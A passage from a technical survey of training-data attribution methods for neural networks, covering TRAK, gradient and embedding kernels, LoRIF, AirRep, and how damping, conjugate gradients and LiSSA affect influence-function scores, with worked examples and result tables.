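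This regression has as many features as the network has parameters. To reduce the number of features, Park and colleagues multiply each gradient by a random Gaussian matrix P with k columns, giving the shorter vector φ(z) = Pᵀg(z). By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, the projection approximately preserves the inner products between gradients, up to a common scale factor that cancels later. This is enough because, under gradient descent with small steps, the linearised model's outputs depend on the gradients only through their inner products. The paper uses k = 4,000 for BERT on QNLI and k = 20,000 for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10. For a network with 300 million weights, storing P would require more than a terabyte even at k = 1,024, so the software generates its entries as needed.

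The third step applies the one-step Newton formula for logistic regression. Stack the projected training gradients as the rows of a matrix Φ, and let R be the diagonal matrix with entries pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The contribution of zᵢ to the output on z is approximately

f(z, θ̂) − f(z, θ̂₋ᵢ) ≈ φ(z)ᵀ(ΦᵀRΦ)⁻¹φᵢ · (1 − pᵢ)/(1 − hᵢ),

where hᵢ is the leverage. This is the rescaled influence estimate with the opposite sign, since it subtracts the output without zᵢ from the output with it. A positive TRAK score means that zᵢ makes the correct label of z more probable.

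Park and colleagues then drop both R and the denominator because neither helped in their experiments, but each omission changes the scale of the scores. No entry of R exceeds 1/4, so dropping R makes an example's score for itself at least four times smaller. The leverages average k/n, which is 0.4 for CIFAR-10 with k = 20,000, so dropping the denominator also has a noticeable effect on scale. TRAK scores are therefore useful for ranking examples but do not estimate how much the output would change.

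The last steps deal with noise from the random seed. Park and colleagues train M models on random subsets of the data, average the two factors of the score separately, and multiply the averages:

τ(z, zᵢ) = S{ [(1/M) Σₘ φₘ(z)ᵀ(ΦₘᵀΦₘ)⁻¹φₘ(zᵢ)] · [(1/M) Σₘ (1 − pₘ(zᵢ))] }.

The function S is a soft threshold. It sets small scores to zero and moves the others towards zero by a fixed amount, on the assumption that only a few training examples matter for any one prediction. Thresholding helped on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but not on the two binary tasks.

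Using random subsets also helps because gradient features, like embeddings, are frozen, so in a single model they still carry whatever the network learned from zᵢ. When each subset is half the data, about half of the M models are trained without zᵢ.

### TRAK's results in 2023

Park and colleagues compared TRAK with Koh and Liang's influence functions and with datamodels, which fit a linear regression directly to the outputs of thousands of models trained on random subsets. For this comparison, they trained five models on each of 100 test subsets.

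| Network and dataset | TRAK | Datamodels | Influence functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-2 (two classes of CIFAR-10) | 0.203 (5 models, 3 min) | 0.162 (1,000 models, 500 min) | – |
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 0.271 (20 models, 20 min) | 0.199 (5,000 models, 2,500 min) | 0.037 (1 model, 20,000 min) |
| BERT, QNLI | 0.416 (10 models, 640 min) | 0.344 (20,000 models, 176,000 min) | 0.114 (1 model, 18,000 min) |
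| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.188 (100 models, 2,920 min) | 0.145 (30,000 models, 525,000 min) | 0.037 (20 models, over 100,000 min) |

The values are LDS, and the times are for one A100 GPU. Datamodels can overtake TRAK if one trains still more models.

The comparison with influence functions confounds several differences, because that baseline used only last-layer gradients and, except on ImageNet, a single model. Other experiments in the paper help separate them. With 100 models and no soft threshold, full gradients reached an LDS of 0.413 on CIFAR-10 and 0.589 on QNLI, while last-layer embeddings in the same formula reached 0.120 and 0.195. Averaging over models also made a large difference, raising TRAK's score on CIFAR-2 from 0.096 with one model to about 0.5 with 100. Vary and colleagues estimate that seed noise caps the LDS on CIFAR-10 at about 0.77, so 0.413 is just over half of the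 achievable score.

On CIFAR-2, removing only the inverse matrix from TRAK's formula lowered the LDS from 0.499 to 0.056, and removing only the factor 1 − pᵢ lowered it to 0.391. Surprisingly, restoring R, which the derivation requires, also lowered the LDS from 0.499 to 0.403. TRAK's accuracy therefore can't be taken simply as evidence that the derivation is right.

Training M models takes the most compute, but checkpoints from the same run can replace some of them. On CIFAR-10, 100 checkpoints from five training runs scored 0.329, compared with 0.355 for 100 separate runs.

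Individual scores are harder to estimate accurately than their sums. On CIFAR-10, TRAK scores from 100 models had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with datamodel scores, though this was higher than the 0.03 for influence functions. Removing the highest-ranked examples still had a large effect on the retrained model. Park and colleagues trained CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and removed the 400 training examples (less than 0.5% of the set) that TRAK ranked highest for a given image and caption. After retraining, the similarity between the image and its caption fell by 0.36 on average, compared with 0.11 when they removed the 400 nearest neighbours in CLIP's embedding space.

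In a test on facts that the language model mT5 had learned during fine-tuning, removing the texts that TRAK ranked highest cut accuracy by 34%. Removing the texts that stated the facts cut it by only 12%, so a text can support an answer without being the reason the model gives it.

### When the linearisation is accurate

The theoretical case for linearising a network comes from very wide ones. Jacot and colleagues proved that the inner products of a network's gradients, called the neural tangent kernel, stay constant during training in the limit of infinite width, as Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) recount in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*. When this kernel is constant, a linear model around the starting parameters describes the whole of training. But infinitely wide networks do not learn features as ordinary ones do, a limitation that Engel,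 Wang and colleagues (2023) discuss in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*.

TRAK requires a weaker assumption because it expands around the final parameters, so the expansion only has to hold between the trained model and the model retrained without an example. This is plausible if retraining starts from the trained parameters, but retraining from scratch may end too far away for the expansion to hold.

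Fine-tuning is a more favourable case than training from scratch, since the parameters often stay close to their pretrained values. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues make this explicit by adding a penalty (κ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² for moving away from the pretrained parameters θ₀. For squared error and a sufficiently smooth network, they prove that after training for time t

‖θₜ − θ₀‖ ≤ C(1 − e^−κt)/κ,

where C depends on the network's smoothness and its initial error. Without the penalty the bound is Ct. At κ = 1 and t = 10, the penalty reduces it from 10C to about C. Their bound on the gap between the network's outputs and those of the linearised model still grows with t, however, so it is informative only for limited training, and too strong a penalty makes the fine-tuned model worse. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) extends the wide-network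 theory to a pretrained start, but again for sufficiently wide, fully connected networks.

Malladi and colleagues found that fine-tuning an ordinary language model can follow the linear theory when the task comes with a meaningful prompt, but does not always do so. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues build on their work.

Engel and colleagues tested linear surrogates directly against the network. They ranked inputs by the probability each model gave the correct class, then correlated the two rankings. Test accuracy is a poor basis for this comparison because two models can be equally accurate and make different mistakes. Surrogates built from approximate tangent kernels tracked the network consistently, including for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and BERT on COLA, a grammar task. However, agreement on the full training set does not guarantee that the two models respond alike when an example is removed.

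*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) analyses that response for smooth models with fewer parameters than training examples. It finds that the linearisation error can be as large as the effect being estimated, while the error from the Newton step is smaller by a factor of about √n. TRAK therefore does not preserve the exact ranking of examples, but it can still separate strong effects from negligible ones.

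A projection that is too small can destroy this separation. Going from d parameters to k dimensions shrinks an example's score for itself to about k/d of its original size, but its scores for unrelated inputs only to √(k/d) of theirs. At k/d = 0.01, the example's score for itself becomes a hundred times smaller and its other scores ten times smaller. In a simulation with 200 parameters, Tong and colleagues divided the 5th percentile of examples' effects on themselves by the 95th percentile of their effects on unrelated inputs. The ratio was 1.66 for the true effects and 1.49 after linearisation. With projection it was 1.42 at k = 150, 0.89 at k = 50 and 0.42 at k = 20.

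Park and colleagues, by contrast, found that the LDS eventually falls as k grows, probably because their networks have more parameters than training examples. The unprojected matrix is then singular, so a small k also acts as regularisation. Tong and colleagues' main theorems therefore do not cover such networks, and in practice one has to choose k by experiment.

### Embeddings and gradients as kernels

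The choice between embeddings and gradients is easier to study in a framework that treats both as kernels, functions that measure the similarity of two inputs. It grew out of representer points, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2018. Take an L2-regularised last layer with weights w, as in the embedding surrogate. At the minimum the gradient of the objective is zero, so

w = Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ, with aᵢ = −(1/(αn)) ∂ℓᵢ/∂fᵢ,

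where φᵢ is now the embedding of example i and α is the strength of the regularisation. The prediction for an input x is therefore exactly Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢᵀφ(x), and each term is one training example's share of it.

A training example's share of a prediction is different from the effect of removing that example. If two identical examples support a prediction, each gets half the credit, but removing one may barely change the prediction because the other remains. Influence scores account for this through the inverse Hessian, which representer points don't use.

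Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023), in *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, generalise the formula to aᵢK(xᵢ, x), where aᵢ is a weight for the training example and K is a kernel. They prove that only this form satisfies a set of five axioms, one of which requires that an example with no effect on its own prediction has no effect on any other prediction. Representer points use the kernel φᵢᵀφ(x), the tangent kernel is gᵢᵀg(x), and influence functions use gᵢᵀH⁻¹g(x). TRAK also has this form before the soft threshold is applied.

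To compare kernels, Tsai and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on two-class versions of four datasets. They removed up to 10% of the training data, starting with the examples that most lowered a prediction, and measured how much the prediction score rose after retraining. They computed the weights aᵢ the same way each time, by adding up each example's loss derivatives over training.

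| Kernel | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Toxicity | AGnews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer embeddings | 3.44 | 2.26 | 1.34 | 2.14 |
| Gradients before training | 3.18 | 1.35 | 0.63 | 1.81 |
| Gradients after training | 3.52 | 3.26 | 2.08 | 2.56 |

Higher is better. The differences on MNIST are within the margin of error, but on CIFAR-10 and Toxicity, gradients taken after training clearly outperform both embeddings and gradients taken before training. The two sets of gradients should have done equally well if the kernel had stayed constant, so these networks did learn features, and it was worth computing the gradients after training.

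### Storing the gradients

Gradient features take up far more space than embeddings. LoGRA, an earlier method for language models, projects the gradient of each layer's weight matrix from both sides and stores the resulting d₁ × d₂ matrix for every training example. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, January 2026) instead stores a rank-c approximation of this matrix, which takes c(d₁ + d₂) numbers. For a GPT-2 small layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, shrinking each side eightfold gives a 96 × 384 matrix with 36,864 entries. A rank-1 approximation of that matrix takes 480 numbers.

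The other obstacle is inverting the curvature matrix, which alone takes more than 80 GB if each side of the same layer is shrunk only fourfold. LoRIF avoids forming the full matrix by keeping only the r largest singular values s of the gradient matrix. With damping λ, it divides by s² + λ along the corresponding directions and by λ along all others.

The saved space allows a larger projection, which improves accuracy. Li and colleagues measured both methods at several sizes on GPT-2 small with WikiText-103.

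| Method | LDS | Storage | Time for 487 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoGRA | 0.137 | 35.9 GiB | 16.4 s |
| LoRIF | 0.139 | 4.1 GiB | 2.9 s |
| LoGRA | 0.214 | 143.7 GiB | 56.3 s |
| LoRIF | 0.207 | 16.6 GiB | 25.5 s |
| LoGRA | 0.312 | 574.9 GiB | 211.1 s |
| LoRIF | 0.343 | 511.0 GiB | 287.1 s |

The savings are large at low and medium accuracy but nearly vanish at the highest accuracy, where LoRIF needs rank 32 and is slower than LoGRA. EK-FAC, which recomputes the training gradients instead of storing them, reached 0.394 but took 20 hours.

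Li and colleagues also tested the predicted effects against leave-one-out retraining on a small task with 1,024 training examples, averaging over 50 seeds. The rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.40 for LoRIF and 0.36 for LoGRA.

Retraining was infeasible for the 70-billion-parameter model Apertus, with its 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. The test was instead to take one extra training step on the top-ranked examples and measure how much the probability of the model's answer rose. It rose by 0.39 percentage points with LoRIF and 0.18 with LoGRA, and LoRIF used 1,335 GiB to LoGRA's 1,815. This test checks whether training on the top examples makes the answer more likely, but not what would happen without them. Building the index still requires computing a gradient for every training example.

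### Training the embedding for attribution

Embeddings take much less storage, but their weakness may be that they weren't trained for data attribution. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents AirRep, which trains GTE-Small, a text encoder with 30 million parameters, to predict the results of fine-tuning. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B on 10,000 subsets of 1,000 examples each and recorded its loss on held-out examples. Given a held-out example and two subsets, the encoder learns to give a higher score to the subset that led to the lower loss on that example. Pairs with nearly equal losses get no weight, since their order may be noise.

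The score for a subset S is

Enc(x)ᵀ Σᵢ aᵢ Enc(zᵢ), where aᵢ ∝ exp|Enc(x)ᵀEnc(zᵢ)|

and the weights aᵢ sum to 1 over S. Examples unrelated to x therefore count for little. An example's contribution also depends on what else is in the subset, unlike in TRAK, where scores simply add up.

On four instruction datasets not used to train the encoder, AirRep's average LDS was 0.262 with 384 numbers per example. LoGRA reached 0.185 with 18,432, and GTE-Small without the extra training reached 0.077. AirRep's margin over LoGRA varied widely, from 0.461 against 0.268 on the safety dataset SafeRLHF to 0.151 against 0.149 on Tulu. Training the encoder without the weights aᵢ gave an average of 0.198, so much of the advantage over LoGRA comes from how AirRep combines examples. The LDS also suits AirRep particularly well, because the encoder learned to rank random subsets by their effect on the loss.

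Once trained, AirRep processes examples about 80 times faster than LoGRA, but training it first requires many fine-tuning runs. Sun and colleagues estimate that a version trained just enough to match a smaller LoGRA, with 1,152 numbers per example, has used the same total compute as LoGRA after about 475,000 examples, at 5.6 GPU-hours each. With 24 GPU-hours, AirRep can process over 100 million examples and LoGRA about 2 million. One encoder can also serve several models. The version trained on results from the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model matched the best gradient methods on Qwen models of up to 7 billion parameters. Sun and colleagues tested AirRep only on fine-tuning, where training thousands of models on small subsets is feasible.

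## Adding a damping term to the Hessian

The surrogates in the last two sections replace the network with a simpler model. Damping keeps the network and replaces H with H + λI, which has the same eigenvectors, so the score becomes

(1/n) Σₖ (vₖᵀ∇f)(vₖᵀ∇ℓ) / (μₖ + λ).

Damping changes each direction's weight from 1/μₖ to 1/(μₖ + λ). This barely affects the weight where the curvature is much larger than λ, but keeps it from rising much above 1/λ where the curvature is close to zero. With λ = 0.01, for example, an eigenvalue of 0.001 gets a weight of about 91 instead of 1,000.

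The weights are all positive only if λ exceeds the size of the most negative eigenvalue. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) explicitly assumes this in its derivation, which doesn't otherwise require the loss to be convex.

### A negative eigenvalue at six levels of damping

Suppose H has eigenvalues 2 and −0.05, and ∇f and ∇ℓ both have a component of 1 along each eigenvector. The table gives the product ∇fᵀ(H + λI)⁻¹∇ℓ, which is the influence score before dividing by n.

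| λ | Part from eigenvalue 2 | Part from eigenvalue −0.05 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −20 | −19.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | −25 | −24.5 |
| 0.06 | 0.49 | 100 | 100.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 20 | 20.5 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 1.05 | 1.39 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

Too little damping makes the score worse. Setting λ = 0.01 moves the negative eigenvalue from −0.05 to −0.04, which is closer to zero, so its inverse grows in magnitude. At λ = 0.05 the matrix has no inverse. Just above that value the score is positive but very unstable. For example, lowering λ from 0.06 to 0.055 doubles the score to about 200.

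Heavy damping removes the instability, but it also removes the information in the Hessian. Once λ is much larger than every eigenvalue, all the weights are close to 1/λ and the score is close to ∇fᵀ∇ℓ/(nλ), a scaled dot product of the two gradients. The dot product here is 2, so at λ = 10 the approximation gives 0.2 before dividing by n, compared with the actual 0.18. Some methods drop the Hessian and use the dot product.

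Even when damping makes the Hessian positive definite, the influence score may not be sensible. The direction with the most negative eigenvalue always gets the largest weight, because its damped eigenvalue is closest to zero. At λ = 0.1, the direction with negative curvature contributes 20 of the score's 20.5, even though the undamped loss has no minimum in that direction. At λ = 1, it still contributes three quarters of the score, and damping has cut the weight of the direction with positive curvature by a third.

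### Damping as a penalty and as a trust region

Koh and Liang justify damping by replacing the loss near the trained parameters with a quadratic. If Δ is the step away from those parameters and any leftover gradient is ignored, removing z means minimising

½ΔᵀHΔ − (1/n)∇ℓᵀΔ + (λ/2)‖Δ‖².

Setting the gradient of the objective to zero gives the damped formula, (H + λI)Δ = (1/n)∇ℓ. The λ term comes from an L2 penalty on the distance from the trained parameters. Weight decay instead penalises the distance from zero, and its curvature already belongs in H because it is part of the training objective. Retraining has no penalty for moving away from the old parameters, so damping itself makes the estimate differ from the result of retraining.

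The quadratic also explains the second row of the table. At λ = 0.01 it still curves downwards along the second eigenvector, so the formula finds a maximum in that direction instead of a minimum. The damping term makes the curve slightly flatter, which moves the maximum further away.

Wei and colleagues point out that the penalty both gives the quadratic a minimum and keeps Δ small, and a second-order expansion is more accurate for small steps. Trust-region methods restrict the step directly, by minimising a quadratic only within a distance r of the current parameters. If the solution lies on the boundary, it satisfies the damped equation for some λ, and a smaller r corresponds to a larger λ. In the two-direction example with n = 100, the step length is 1 at λ = 0.06, 0.2 at λ = 0.1 and 0.011 at λ = 1.

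The comparison is loose, because influence functions use one λ for all training examples. A gradient ten times as large still produces a step ten times as long. The examples with the longest steps get no extra damping, even though the expansion is least reliable for them.

Distance in parameter space also depends on how the network's weights are scaled. For a single parameter with curvature μ, and gradients a for the measured quantity and b for the training example, the undamped product is ab/μ and the damped one is ab/(μ + λ). If we double the parameter and compensate elsewhere so that the network computes the same function, both gradients halve and the curvature falls to a quarter. The undamped product is unchanged, but the damped one becomes ab/(μ + 4λ). Doubling the weights into a ReLU unit and halving those coming out therefore changes the damped scores without changing the network's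 predictions.

### Conjugate gradients

With damping, conjugate gradients and LiSSA compute the inverse-Hessian-vector product A⁻¹v, where A = H + λI and v = ∇f. Both need only products of H with a vector. Pearlmutter's technique computes such a product for one training example in about the time it takes to compute one gradient, without forming H.

Conjugate gradients computes A⁻¹v by solving a minimisation problem. If A is positive definite, A⁻¹v is the vector t that minimises ½tᵀAt − vᵀt.

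1. Start at t = 0 with the residual r = v and the search direction d = v.
2. Move along d by the step length rᵀr / dᵀAd, which reaches the lowest point on that line.
3. Recompute the residual, r = v − At.
4. Choose a new direction that combines the residual with the previous direction, so that the next step does not undo earlier progress.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the residual is small.

Each iteration takes a full pass through the training data. An exact answer can need as many iterations as there are parameters, but far fewer usually give a good approximation. Damping also speeds up convergence, since the number of iterations grows roughly with the square root of the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of A. In the two-direction example, raising λ from 0.06 to 1 lowers this ratio from 206 to 3.2.

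The denominator dᵀAd is the curvature along the search direction, and it is guaranteed to be positive only if A is positive definite. In the undamped example, the curvature is 1.95 along the first direction and −0.23 along the second, so the quadratic falls without limit along the second. A program that doesn't check the sign still takes the step and arrives at the saddle point, t = (0.5, −20), which gives the product −19.5 in the first row of the table. In a network with millions of parameters, a search direction can also have almost zero curvature, which makes the step very large.

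### LiSSA

Conjugate gradients is slow on large datasets because every iteration uses all the training examples. LiSSA, which Agarwal and colleagues developed for second-order optimisation, uses a random example or a small batch at each step. It starts from s₀ = v and repeats

sⱼ = v + (I − A/c) sⱼ₋₁,

where c is a scaling constant, and divides the result by c at the end. Written out, this is the series v + (I − A/c)v + (I − A/c)²v + …, which adds up to cA⁻¹v if it converges. Replacing A by its value on an independent random batch at each step leaves the average result unchanged and adds noise, which one reduces by averaging several runs.

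For logistic regression on digits, Koh and Liang averaged ten runs of 5,000 steps each, with one example per step. This took 50,000 Hessian-vector products, fewer than the 55,000 training images, and the scores still closely matched the results of retraining. A single run was enough to identify the most influential images.

Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue μ, each step multiplies the latest term of the series by 1 − (μ + λ)/c. The terms shrink only if μ + λ lies between 0 and 2c. A large enough c keeps μ + λ below 2c, but if μ + λ is negative, the factor exceeds 1 for every positive c. For example, with μ + λ = −0.04 and c = 10, the factor is 1.004, and after 5,000 steps the latest term is about 470 million times the first. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) say they added damping of 0.01 because of this failure to converge.

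The LiSSA approximation itself may not lose much accuracy. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) compared LiSSA with exact inversion on small networks trained on the Iris flower dataset. LiSSA's estimates correlated only slightly less with the results of retraining, although the difference grew with network depth.

### How stopping LiSSA early adds damping

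LiSSA is equivalent to gradient descent on the quadratic that conjugate gradients minimises, with a learning rate of 1/c. Gradient descent makes fast progress in steep directions and slow progress in flat ones, so stopping it early leaves the flat directions with less weight than they should have. After J terms of the series, the weight of a direction is

[1 − (1 − (μ + λ)/c)^J] / (μ + λ).

In steep directions the power is close to zero, so the weight is close to 1/(μ + λ), as intended. But as μ + λ approaches zero, the weight approaches J/c instead of growing without limit. Stopping after J terms is therefore roughly equivalent to adding a further c/J to the damping in the flat directions.

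Stopping LiSSA after a finite number of steps acts like extra damping, which can be larger than the damping the user chose. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) uses default LiSSA settings of λ = 0.001, c = 5 and 1,000 steps. A direction with zero curvature should then have a weight of 1/λ = 1,000, but LiSSA gives it a weight of 181, as if λ were 0.0055.

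Wei and colleagues ran LiSSA for 5,000 steps with λ = 0.01 and, for each dataset, chose the smallest c between 10 and 500 at which it did not diverge. With the recursion above, the effective damping of a flat direction would be 0.010 at c = 10 and 0.105 at c = 500. Two experiments with the same λ can therefore differ tenfold in how much they damp flat directions.

Stopping LiSSA early can also hide the fact that the damped Hessian is not positive definite. If μ + λ = −0.001, exact inversion gives a weight of −1,000, while LiSSA with c = 5 and 1,000 steps gives +221. The run looks stable, but the estimate would diverge with enough steps.

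### Tests against retraining

Koh and Liang tested damping on a convolutional network that had not converged after 500,000 iterations. The network had 2,616 parameters and was trained on a tenth of the MNIST digit images, so it was small enough to retrain many times. Its Hessian was not positive definite, so they set λ = 0.01 and computed the scores with conjugate gradients. For one misclassified test image, they took the 100 training images with the largest predicted influence and removed each in turn, training for another 30,000 steps from the trained parameters after each removal. The predicted and actual changes in loss had a Pearson correlation of 0.86.

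That is a good result for a network that violates the assumptions, but the conditions were favourable. The warm start kept each retrained network close to the original, and the test covered only the examples with the largest predicted effects.

Basu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a similar network and found that the correlation depended on both the test image and the training images. With weight decay, the rank correlation for the most influential training images ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images. The correlation was much lower for training images at the 30th percentile of influence. For the test image with the highest loss, the Pearson correlation was 0.95 with weight decay during training and 0.41 without it.

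Damping after training does not make up for missing weight decay. Basu and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of five units on Iris. With weight decay, its influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the results of retraining. Without weight decay, the Hessian was singular, and when they added damping of 0.001 to make it invertible, the correlation was only 0.508. Weight decay changes the training objective and therefore the trained network and its curvature, whereas damping changes only the influence calculation after training.

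The general size of this difference is less certain. Epifano and colleagues ran a similar Iris experiment 50 times for each setting, retraining only the top layer. Regularised networks again had somewhat higher correlations, but the difference between model types was not significant in an analysis of variance.

Damped influence functions need a different kind of test on a language model, because removing a single text has little measurable effect. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, applied damped influence functions to BERT. They froze the first eight of its twelve layers and fine-tuned the rest on 10,000 examples. One version classified the sentiment of film reviews, and the other judged whether one sentence follows from another. Scoring all 10,000 training examples for one test input took about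 ten minutes on a single GPU.

Han and colleagues checked the scores by removing a tenth of the training data at a time and retraining with five random seeds. The table shows the average change in the model's confidence in its original prediction, in per cent.

| Training examples removed | Sentiment | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Most helpful 10% | −6.00 ± 1.12 | −11.62 ± 2.09 |
| Most harmful 10% | +0.17 ± 0.50 | +2.01 ± 1.44 |
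| 10% with scores nearest zero | −1.30 ± 0.54 | +1.01 ± 0.97 |
| Random 10% | −1.67 ± 0.54 | +0.13 ± 1.07 |

The scores clearly identified helpful examples. The evidence that they identified harmful ones is weaker, especially on the inference task, where removing those examples had about the same effect, given the margins of error, as removing examples with scores near zero. Han and colleagues did not compare predicted changes with actual ones, so the test does not show whether individual scores were the right size. They also did not compare the scores with undamped gradient dot products, which might have found many of the same helpful examples.

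That comparison is especially relevant to the LiSSA runs of Han and colleagues, which used λ = 0.003, a scaling constant c of 10,000 and 2,500 steps. With the recursion given earlier, these settings limit the weight of a flat direction to 2,500/10,000 = 0.25, which corresponds to damping of about 4. Some programs instead add λ after dividing the Hessian by c. The recursion then converges within 2,500 steps, as Han and colleagues report theirs did, but the effective damping is cλ = 30. Either way, the effective damping is more than a thousand times the stated λ, and all directions with curvature well below the effective damping get nearly the same weight.

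### Choosing λ

The most negative eigenvalue of H sets a lower limit on λ, and Hessian-vector products are enough to estimate it. Power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a random vector by H, finds the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value. If that eigenvalue is positive, subtracting it from every eigenvalue and running the iteration again finds the most negative one. But knowing the limit is not enough to choose λ, because a value just above it gives unstable scores, as the two-direction example shows.

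Han and colleagues chose λ so that LiSSA would converge in a reasonable time. This is a common practical concern, but a λ chosen for speed does not necessarily give accurate scores.

The choice of λ matters more because it can change the order of the scores as well as their scale. Suppose that the two-direction case has a second training example with gradient (3, 0.5), while the first has gradient (1, 1). At λ = 0.1, the second example's product is 11.4, compared with 20.5 for the first. At λ = 1, the second example's product is higher, at 1.53 compared with 1.39. The order changes at λ ≈ 0.73 because stronger damping reduces the relative weight of the direction where the first example has the larger gradient component.

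Wang and colleagues measured how much this matters. They varied the settings of several attribution methods on an MNIST classifier, a ResNet-9 trained on two classes of CIFAR-10, and GPT-2 on WikiText-2, and computed the LDS from 50 retrained models. For influence functions with conjugate gradients, raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS. Since the LDS depends only on how the scores rank subsets of the data, λ must have changed that ranking, not just the scale of the scores. The study did not compare the rankings at different values of λ, so it does not show how many examples changed rank.

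The best λ also depended on the model, the dataset and other settings. TRAK and LoGRA became more sensitive to λ as the number of projected dimensions grew. This helps explain why Park and colleagues, whose default is no damping, found that TRAK's LDS eventually fell with larger projections. Wang and colleagues found that a projection to 8,192 dimensions did poorly with weak damping but gave the best results once they tuned λ.

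Wei and colleagues instead judged influence scores by training an already trained network further, with and without a given example, and averaging the difference over 100 random seeds. Scores from conjugate gradients and LiSSA agreed with these differences better at λ = 0.01 than at 0.001, and agreement kept improving as λ increased. Plain gradient dot products, the limit of heavy damping, often agreed even better after a little further training but became less accurate as training continued.

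The early-stopping argument suggests why. If the model is trained further for T steps of gradient descent with learning rate η, the weight on a nearly flat direction cannot be much above ηT, so short training acts like damping of about 1/(ηT). The best λ may therefore depend on the length of the further training, and a value tuned on short warm-start runs may be too large for longer ones.

One safeguard is to repeat a comparison at several levels of damping. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) does this for a two-layer network on MNIST and FashionMNIST, using five values of λ from 0.005 to 0.1. But measuring accuracy in any such comparison requires retrained models.

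### Selecting λ without retraining

Wang and colleagues propose a way to choose λ from the trained model alone. Their analysis replaces the Hessian with the empirical Fisher matrix F, the average of ∇ℓ∇ℓᵀ over the training examples. In their experiments, the LDS usually rose with λ to a single peak and then fell. They prove, under several technical assumptions, that a smoothed version of the LDS does rise when λ is small. They also derive a condition under which it is still rising, but one side of that condition depends on retrained models. The other side is

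ξ = t₂ / √(t₁t₃), where tₖ = ∇fᵀ(F + λI)⁻ᵏ F∇f.

ξ lies between 0 and 1. Let qᵢ be the component of ∇f along the i-th eigenvector of F, and φᵢ the corresponding eigenvalue. Then ξ is the mean of the damped weights 1/(φᵢ + λ) divided by their root mean square, where both averages count each direction in proportion to qᵢ²φᵢ/(φᵢ + λ). Very heavy damping makes the weights nearly equal, so ξ is close to 1. When a few nearly flat directions have far larger weights than the rest, ξ is small. At ξ = 0.5, the standard deviation of the weights is about 1.7 times their mean, so the curvature still has a substantial effect on the score.

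The procedure averages ξ over a set of test examples at several candidate values of λ and selects the λ whose average is closest to 0.5. This target comes from experiments, not from the theorem. Targets of 0.4 and 0.6 worked about as well because ξ changes quickly with λ in that range.

Wang and colleagues tried the procedure in six settings, from logistic regression on MNIST to a transformer trained on piano music. The selected λ generally gave a much higher LDS than no damping and was often close to the best value. The procedure also worked for TRAK, which the theory does not cover directly. They also tried a simpler rule, setting λ to a fixed quantile of F's eigenvalues, but none of the five quantiles they tested did well in every setting.

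The procedure solves only part of the damping problem for a non-convex network. The matrix F has no negative eigenvalues, so λ only has to control directions that are flat or nearly flat. If the Hessian is used instead, its negative eigenvalues can make t₁ or t₃ negative, and ξ may then not be a real number.

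## Replacing the Hessian with a matrix that has no negative eigenvalues

A damping term large enough to outweigh the Hessian's negative eigenvalues also distorts the directions in which the loss already curves upwards. The alternative is to replace H with a related matrix that has no negative eigenvalues. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026), a study of vision-language models, shows the problem this avoids. With the raw Hessian, its solver kept encountering negative curvature and stopping early. The largest influence score was 0.19 with the solver set to 10 iterations, 0.35 with 40 and 3.31 with 160, so the scores depended heavily on how long the solver ran.

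### Two sources of curvature

For one training example, let ŷ be the network's outputs, which in a classifier are usually the logits, the numbers that the softmax turns into probabilities. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of ŷ with respect to the parameters, and let g and H_y be the gradient and Hessian of the loss with respect to ŷ. The gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters is Jᵀg. Both factors depend on the parameters, so differentiating again gives two terms:

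∇²ℓ = JᵀH_yJ + Σₖ gₖ∇²ŷₖ.

Averaging over the training examples gives the Hessian as H = G + R. The Gauss–Newton Hessian G is the average of JᵀH_yJ and comes from the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's outputs. The residual R is the average of the other term and comes from the curvature of the network.

If the loss is convex in the outputs, H_y has no negative eigenvalues, so for any direction v

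vᵀGv = average of (Jv)ᵀH_y(Jv) ≥ 0.

G therefore has no negative eigenvalues either. If H has a negative eigenvalue along v, that curvature must come from R.

Both parts appear in a network with two weights, a and b, and output ŷ = ab. It has one training example with target 1 and loss ½(ab − 1)², so J = (b, a), H_y = 1 and g = ab − 1. When a = b, both G and R have eigenvectors along (1, 1) and (1, −1). Moving the weights along (1, 1) changes the output, while moving them along (1, −1) leaves it unchanged to first order.

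| a = b | G along (1, 1) | R along (1, 1) | H along (1, 1) | G along (1, −1) | R along (1, −1) | H along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.75 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 1.62 | −0.19 | 1.43 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

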